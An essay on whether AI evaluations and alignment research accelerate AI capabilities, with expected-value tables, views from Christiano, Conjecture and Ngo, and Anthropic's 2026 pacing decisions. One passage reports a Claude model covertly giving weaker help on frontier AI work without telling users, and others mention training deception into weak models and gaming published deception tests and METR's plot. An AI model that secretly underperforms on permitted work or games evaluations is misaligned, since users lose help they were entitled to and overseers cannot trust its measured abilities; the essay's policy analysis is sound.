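The available comparisons are between skills that all have benchmarks, though developers pay more attention to some than to others. Rein told AXRP that time horizons have doubled at similar rates for METR's software tasks and for question-answering, but more slowly for self-driving. The rate was also similar for operating a computer through its screen, but models could only manage tasks of a couple of minutes when their horizon for software was around two hours. Software and mathematics therefore seem to be ahead, but this does not show that benchmarks caused their lead. Developers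 had good reasons to train on coding anyway, because it is a large market and programs can easily check the answers.

The timing also does not clearly suggest that the coding tests caused the faster progress. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's measure began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024, and that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers many more skills, sped up by a similar amount at about the same time. Something broader, such as reinforcement learning on reasoning, explains this better than one benchmark does, especially since SWE-bench Verified came out several months after the change.

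Critics of METR worry that its graph gives companies a common target for the skills that would let AI improve itself. One METR employee, speaking personally, replied that if this were a major effect, companies would be asking METR how to make their models better agents, and would be publishing or leaking plans to reach a 16-hour horizon by a certain quarter. The semiconductor industry probably did speed up by planning around Moore's law, the expected doubling in the number of components on a chip, but a time horizon is harder to plan around. The researcher at a leading developer also says that his company cares about long tasks for its own reasons, not because of METR's benchmark. Both have an interest in this conclusion, but their reasons are plausible.

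The price of training tasks is stronger evidence that developers could have managed without public tests. Barber and Denain report that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, so 500 tasks, the number in SWE-bench Verified, would cost $100,000 to $1 million. They cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in a year. The market was much smaller in 2024, so a free, carefully checked test was harder to replace then than now. But OpenAI checked the problems for its own use and could have kept the checked set private.

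A better estimate would need an experiment. For example, an evaluator could build tests for several pairs of similar skills, then publish one randomly chosen test from each pair and keep the other private. If models improved faster over the next year at the skills with published tests, on both the original problems and new ones, publication would be the likely cause.

### The case for publishing capability information

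In 2023, Paul Christiano argued in detail for sharing information about what language models and agents can do. This information included test tasks, results and descriptions of strengths and weaknesses, even where these might help somebody build a slightly better agent. He had a stake in the question because he ran the organisation in which METR began.

Christiano's main argument was that people who underestimate AI take too few precautions. A company may protect a model poorly because it does not realise what a thief could do with the model, or may wrongly assume that the model can't recognise a test. Governments also respond to evidence of dangerous abilities. He thought that realistic improvements in public understanding could reduce risk by tens of per cent.

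He expected the acceleration to be much smaller. Researchers who build language models already have a good sense of what the models can do, so published results mostly inform people outside the field. The companies pushing hardest were already limited by chips, money and trained staff. Recent progress had also come mainly from larger and more efficient models, which developers could build without knowing in detail what the models could do. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were 5 to 10 times as large as the harms.

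Christiano also applied his argument about the overhang of unused potential to agents. He guessed that if better agents bring AI forward by a day now, later progress slows by about half a day. He valued a day at the later stage about twice as much, so the two effects cancel. But he accepted that the later slowdown could be from 0 to 0.9 days.

Christiano thought agents were an unusually safe form of AI because they would work through steps that people could understand. Oliver Habryka replied that the fastest way to build agents would be to train them end to end in complicated environments, which would make them hard to check. The growth of the market for training environments fits Habryka's prediction better. Habryka still thought that sharing information about capabilities was good overall, since that conclusion does not depend on agents being safe.

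Other safety researchers mostly agreed. In 2023, Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy asked 47 experienced people whether it should pay for better measurements of what language models can do. Thirty replied, of whom 25 were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative and four had no idea. Nate Soares, one of the four, feared that evaluations would create a false sense of security and that nobody had a workable plan for responding to bad results. A critic pointed out that Cotra had chosen the respondents herself and that the survey was not anonymous. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded the work and says that developers have since used several of the resulting benchmarks to test leading models before release.

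METR tries to publish its findings without making its tests easy to train on. It keeps many tasks private, mainly so that models do not learn the answers, and avoids presenting the results as a league table. These measures give only partial protection. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had published descriptions of many tasks, and that few tasks fell within some ranges of length. Several of those few came from cybersecurity contests, so a developer could raise its model's time horizon by training on similar contests. Even a private test becomes a target if developers know roughly what it measures and care about the result.

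### What evaluations are worth in an easy world

Christiano was mainly concerned with AI taking control from people. If alignment is easy, that danger is small and much of the benefit he describes disappears. He guesses that the benefits are 5 to 10 times the harm. If so, publishing is still worthwhile as long as more than 10 to 20 per cent of the benefits remain and the harm is unchanged.

Tests for misuse keep most of their value. A company that underestimates how much its model could help someone make a biological weapon may release it with weak safeguards, even if the model is well aligned. Developers also have little commercial reason to train towards such a test, because few customers want help with dangerous pathogens. The case for cybersecurity tests is less clear, because companies will pay for a model that finds weaknesses in their software. A good hacking test can therefore both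 measure a danger and guide product development.

Evaluations can also warn people about how fast AI is changing. Rein expects that AI which takes over most AI research could quickly concentrate power in one company, and this could happen with aligned systems too. METR has published an independent assessment of how much AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic in October 2026. Governments could use such assessments to decide when to act. As Open Philanthropy says, rules that apply once AI reaches a certain level of ability depend on accurate evaluations. Safety commitments, such as the ones 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024, often include rules of this kind.

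Accurate evaluations are getting harder to provide because models eventually score near the maximum on useful tests. METR (2026) says even its expanded set of tasks is nearly saturated. Evaluators must then build harder tests, and developers can train towards each new one. If alignment is easy, a harder test of general reasoning may add little safety, but a test of whether a model can help a beginner make a weapon may still change what a company releases.

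### An estimate of the acceleration

SWE-bench Verified was in general use for about 80 weeks. Suppose it made progress in software engineering a few per cent faster during that time than the original SWE-bench and companies' own tests would have. The effect on powerful AI also depends on how important software is. Earlier examples treated a single skill as one of ten equally important abilities, giving it a weight of one tenth, but software may deserve more because developers use coding models to build better AI. The table multiplies 80 weeks by the increase in speed and by the weight.

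| Increase in the speed of software progress | Software has 10% of the weight | Software has 30% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13 hours | 1.7 days |
| 5% | 2.8 days | 8.4 days |
| 10% | 5.6 days | 17 days |

The percentages are guesses. The top row is the most plausible, because the original test already existed and was good enough for developers to copy its format. A 10 per cent increase would need evidence that OpenAI's cleaner version led companies to make much better training choices.

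With a 1 per cent increase and a weight of 30 per cent, SWE-bench Verified brought powerful AI forward by 1.7 days. Doubling this to include the other benchmarks gives about three and a half days. MATH probably accounts for much of the added time, since it gave developers thousands of problems with checkable answers before such problems were easy to buy. But companies would have built or bought similar tests eventually, and perhaps half the effect will have disappeared by the time powerful AI arrives.

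A reasonable central guess for evaluations made by safety researchers is therefore about two days of acceleration, within a range from zero to two and a half weeks. The upper end uses the 5 per cent row with the higher weight, doubles the result to include the other benchmarks, and assumes that nobody would have replaced them. If each week of acceleration adds 0.01 percentage points of risk, as in the earlier invented example, two days add about 0.003 points. If the risk of catastrophic misuse is 1 per cent, evaluations would offset this by removing about 1/350 of that risk.

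## Choosing what to fund, publish and hold back

Funders have to decide whether to support a project before anyone knows how hard alignment is. They can estimate the project's benefits and harms at each level of difficulty, then weight the estimates by how likely they think each level is.

### A calculation across three worlds

In this example, a project reduces the risk of catastrophe only in a medium world, and it also makes powerful AI arrive sooner. All figures are invented and are in percentage points of catastrophic risk.

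| | Easy world | Medium world | Hard world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of the project | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Cost of each week of acceleration | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives one reason why faster AI development is worse when alignment needs further research. Researchers use existing AI systems for safety work, and if development goes twice as fast, they have half as long to work with each generation.

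A funder who gives the three worlds probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 per cent would calculate:

- expected benefit = 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 points
- expected cost per week = (0.4 × 0.005) + (0.4 × 0.01) + (0.2 × 0.02) = 0.01 points

The project therefore breaks even at two weeks of acceleration. The table shows the effect of raising the funder's confidence that alignment is easy, and then of changing the value of a week in an easy world.

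| Probabilities (easy/medium/hard) | One week sooner in an easy world | Expected benefit | Expected cost per week | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40/40/20 | Costs 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 weeks |
| 90/8/2 | Costs 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.0057 | 0.7 weeks |
| 90/8/2 | Neutral | 0.004 | 0.0012 | 3.3 weeks |
| 90/8/2 | Gains 0.005 | 0.004 | −0.0033 | None |

From the first row to the second, the benefit falls by 80 per cent because a medium world is one-fifth as likely. The expected harm per week of acceleration falls by only 43 per cent because acceleration still does harm in an easy world. Even so, an 8 per cent chance of a medium world justifies almost five days of acceleration.

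In the second row, nearly four-fifths of the weekly harm comes from the easy world, where people disagree about whether speed is bad at all. If aligned AI would do enough good by arriving sooner, as in the last row, the spillover is a gain, so no amount of it makes the project harmful. The same change matters much less at 40/40/20, where it raises the break-even point from 2 weeks to 3.3. Someone almost certain that alignment is easy should therefore think hardest about whether speed is good, while someone unsure how hard it is needs a better estimate of the project's benefit in a medium world.

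A benefit of 0.05 points is a lot for one project. If the benefit were a thousandth of that, the break-even point would be 20 minutes of acceleration at 40/40/20 and 7 minutes at 90/8/2. The rough estimate for an average safety researcher was five minutes of acceleration per year of work, so a year's work with this smaller benefit would fall below both break-even points, the second one narrowly.

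### Which project to fund

The probabilities can change which project is better even when spillovers are tiny. Suppose a second project makes AI harder to misuse, reduces risk by 0.005 points in every world and doesn't accelerate AI. With probabilities of 40/40/20, the alignment project is better if it brings powerful AI forward by less than a week and a half. At 90/8/2, the misuse project is better even if the alignment project has no spillover, because the alignment project's expected benefit is only 0.004 points.

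Alignment research can also increase misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that, at least with current techniques, a large increase in government funding for alignment research could lower the risk of misalignment but raise the risk of misuse. If the example project added 0.002 points of misuse risk in an easy world, its expected benefit at 90/8/2 would fall to 0.0022 points and its break-even point would fall to less than three days.

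Anthropic describes its research as a portfolio. It concentrates on intermediate scenarios, where it expects safety research to make the most difference, but tries to choose work that would also be useful if alignment proves easy. This makes sense for a funder who is unsure how hard alignment is, because the value of such work depends less on getting the probabilities right.

Funders should also account for spillovers that are unlikely but large. Nate Soares points out that unconventional research is less likely to speed up AI but could speed it up a lot, whereas somebody else would probably have made a mainstream advance within months. A 1 per cent chance of speeding up AI by 20 weeks has the same expected effect as a certain speed-up of 1.4 days.

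### What scale of model to use

Anthropic gives several reasons for doing safety research on large models. Some dangers may appear only in systems near human level, methods such as debate don't work on small models, and researchers need to know how a method's effects change with scale. Anthropic also accepts that this research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

Running a safety experiment on a large model that already exists adds little to anyone's capabilities. But if a company trains a more powerful model because its safety team needs one, the acceleration from that model counts against the project. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admits to a similar tension in the company's strategy. He thinks that a leading company has more influence on how others behave, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

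A reasonable rule is to use the smallest existing model on which the experiment could come out differently if the researchers' hypothesis were wrong. Using too small a model wastes the work, as Christiano found when he underestimated the model size that debate would need. Some experiments are also safer on small models. Anthropic trains traits such as deception into models too weak to be dangerous, to see how the traits develop. It said in 2023 that it did not plan to do this with models capable of serious harm.

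### Whether to publish, and to whom

A project can be worth doing even if its results are not worth publishing. The safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan have proposed criteria for interpretability, based on how much a result helps alignment compared with how much it could help capabilities:

- Foundational insights into how networks work carry the most risk, because they can lead to new architectures or training methods. Researchers should first show such results to a few trusted people and organisations.
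- Methods that only detect something inside a model, such as probes, carry less risk.
- More evidence for a known finding, such as another example of a familiar circuit, carries very little risk.
- Researchers who are unsure should ask someone more experienced, and be cautious by default because nobody can take back a published idea. Beginners without a mentor need not worry much, since their first project is very unlikely to do serious harm.

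The advice on probes is now the most outdated, because researchers at Goodfire have since used probes as rewards for training. Hobbhahn and Chan also warn that developers might train models to pass published tests for deception, so evaluators should keep some tests private. They expect a few publications to do most of the good and most of the harm, so a record of harmless papers is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless.

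Alignment research can be shared with four audiences, each larger than the last: trusted colleagues given a private document, readers of an alignment forum, readers of public preprints, and people who attend a major conference. Most of the direct benefit comes from a small community of alignment researchers, while larger audiences include more people who mainly want to improve capabilities. However, a popular social media thread can bring a forum post to the largest audience of all.

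The calculation across worlds can also help researchers choose between publishing results and sharing them privately. Suppose sharing the example project's results privately would preserve 80 per cent of the benefit of publishing them and cause 10 per cent of the acceleration. At 40/40/20, publishing is better only if it would bring powerful AI forward by less than about three days. At 90/8/2, the limit is about one day. A result that would cause a week of acceleration if published is still worth finding at 40/40/20, but sharing it privately is better than publishing it.

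*The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* considers a similar comparison but objects that real numbers are almost impossible to find and that people's intuitions about their own important ideas are rarely honest. It suggests that it may be safer not to share a result openly if the benefit depends on something unknowable. This is good advice when a result could greatly improve capabilities, but applying it to all research would keep most of it private, because almost every benefit depends on something unknown.

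There are also options between secrecy and full publication. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes four levels of disclosure:

1. Publish everything that the law allows.
2. Publish the work without the details that would increase capabilities.
3. Give the sensitive material only to approved outsiders, who can check the results.
4. Announce that the result exists and why it is being held back, then release it later.

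A developer could publish evidence that a safety method works while withholding a training trick that made the experiment cheaper, as drug companies do when they publish trial data without explaining how to manufacture the drug.

### Whether to build a product

Releasing a product can speed up AI development much more than the research behind it, as ChatGPT showed. Besides keeping most of its capabilities research private, Anthropic said in 2023 that it tried to be careful about demonstrating new abilities. It waited to start releasing Claude models until they were less far ahead of what the public could already use. Waiting reduces the acceleration from each release, but if every company follows the same rule, the least patient one determines how soon the others release.

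In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and moved away from firm commitments about when it would pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account from inside the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

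In September, Anthropic CEO Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The company would also wait 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research if that model advanced the frontier. Amodei had recommended waiting 60 to 90 days, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

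Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate. If there are six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely powerful AI, as he supposes, 14-day waits would add up to at most 12 weeks, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter, because older models could continue the research during each wait.

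The six-week delay is also likely to postpone powerful AI by less than six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that the delay is "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That small gap also means a rival could soon build a model as good as the one Anthropic delayed. But even a few days' delay to powerful AI would be far more than the minutes or hours at stake in an ordinary safety project. Managers who want to limit acceleration should therefore consider when their company trains and releases models before they consider most of its alignment papers.

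### How strong the case for advancing capabilities must be

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by staff at the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that researchers need an overwhelming case before they advance capabilities for the sake of alignment. A plausible case is not enough, because money and prestige encourage people to find one. Any group can also act alone, so if ten groups each independently have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that an advance is safe, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead.

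Conjecture's staff also argue that small early advances have large effects because progress compounds. A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind replied that this is not true of exponential growth. Suppose capabilities double every year and a discovery raises them by 1 per cent. Every later level then arrives about five days sooner, no matter how far away it was.

Early advances could matter more if AI improves itself. In a simple model where the growth rate rises in proportion to capabilities, a 1 per cent gain brings the end point forward by 36 days if it comes ten years before that point, but by only 3.6 days if it comes one year before. METR's November 2026 finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help is some evidence of such feedback. However, replaceability removes much or all of the extra effect of an early discovery.

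The same commenter doubted that alignment researchers face strong incentives to advance capabilities. Where the commenter had worked, discomfort about adding to the danger and social pressure to work on safety seemed to matter more.

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that alignment researchers would never get anything done if they had to show that their work had no capabilities spillover. Renewable energy researchers, he says, could not work either if their research had to produce no carbon emissions. He finds the distinction between alignment and capabilities useful when an individual chooses a project, but too disputed to organise a society around.

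Someone replied to Ngo that solving alignment early does no harm, while gaining capabilities before solving alignment is dangerous. They concluded that advancing capabilities without a much larger benefit to alignment would be needlessly risky unless people knew that alignment was the easier problem. Ngo disputed only the claim that anyone knows which problem is easier.

The two sides are therefore closer than they seem. Conjecture's staff are mainly criticising people who advance capabilities on purpose, while Ngo is defending research that does so as a side effect. A high standard of proof makes sense for deliberate advances, because they speed up AI a lot and benefit alignment indirectly. Demanding overwhelming proof from an ordinary alignment project would prevent a lot of useful work to avoid a few minutes of acceleration. Conjecture's argument also assumes that unaligned AI has more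 than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, which someone who thinks alignment is probably easy may not accept.

Concern about the side effects of alignment research need not mean halting it, either. *Position* (2026) warns that people could misuse alignment methods, including for censorship, but opposes stopping the research. It cites reported suicides linked to poorly aligned chatbots and argues that alignment becomes more important as AI acts with less supervision.

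### What secrecy costs

Keeping research private makes mistakes harder to find. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that none cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample is too small to give a precise rate, but if outside checks are rare for published work, they will be rarer for secret work. Secrecy also makes it harder for newcomers to learn from existing results, and may lead other researchers to repeat work.

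Caution can also change who does capabilities research. A commenter on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* worried that the people most concerned about safety would hold back, leaving the work to people who expect no problems. This matters most when those who expect no problems would soon make the same advance anyway.

Anthropic encountered another drawback of holding capabilities back in June 2026. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company had made the model give weaker help with developing frontier AI, without telling users. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, and said it wanted to avoid accelerating the developers most willing to break its terms. Researchers accused it of secret sabotage. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic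 could still use its best model for frontier research while limiting everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power. The company apologised and decided to make the limits visible.

If alignment is easy, such an imbalance could be more dangerous than the acceleration that secrecy prevents. Being open about the limits avoids the deception but not the imbalance, so outsiders need a way to challenge the limits. Navaie proposes that at least one external expert help decide what to withhold, and that the reviewers sign a public record that sets a date for reconsidering the decision.

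### Signs that a judgement is going wrong

None of these signs proves that a project is harmful, but each is a reason for a funder or manager to check the reasoning again:

- **Somebody calls product work safety research without naming a risk it reduces.** If the company would do the same work just as soon for commercial reasons, safety funding adds little or nothing.
- **The difficulty of alignment changes with the argument.** A team may describe alignment as hard when it asks for money and easy when someone asks about spillovers.
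- **Replaceability reduces only the harm.** The estimate should reduce the safety benefit too.
- **The project supposedly helps alignment more than capabilities, but nobody estimates either effect.** Most of the ways that research could improve safety lie in the future, so people can easily reach the conclusion they want.
- **Only people who gain from the project have judged it.** They may gain money, prestige or access to better models, so somebody without these interests should review the decision.
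- **A restriction has no stated reason or review date.** It may be protecting a commercial advantage or hiding weak evidence.
- **A company's actions don't match its warnings.** Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accuses Anthropic of this, because it warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it. Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, and that careful developers can make the risks very small. His argument would be more convincing if Anthropic had adopted the 60 to 90 days that he recommended.
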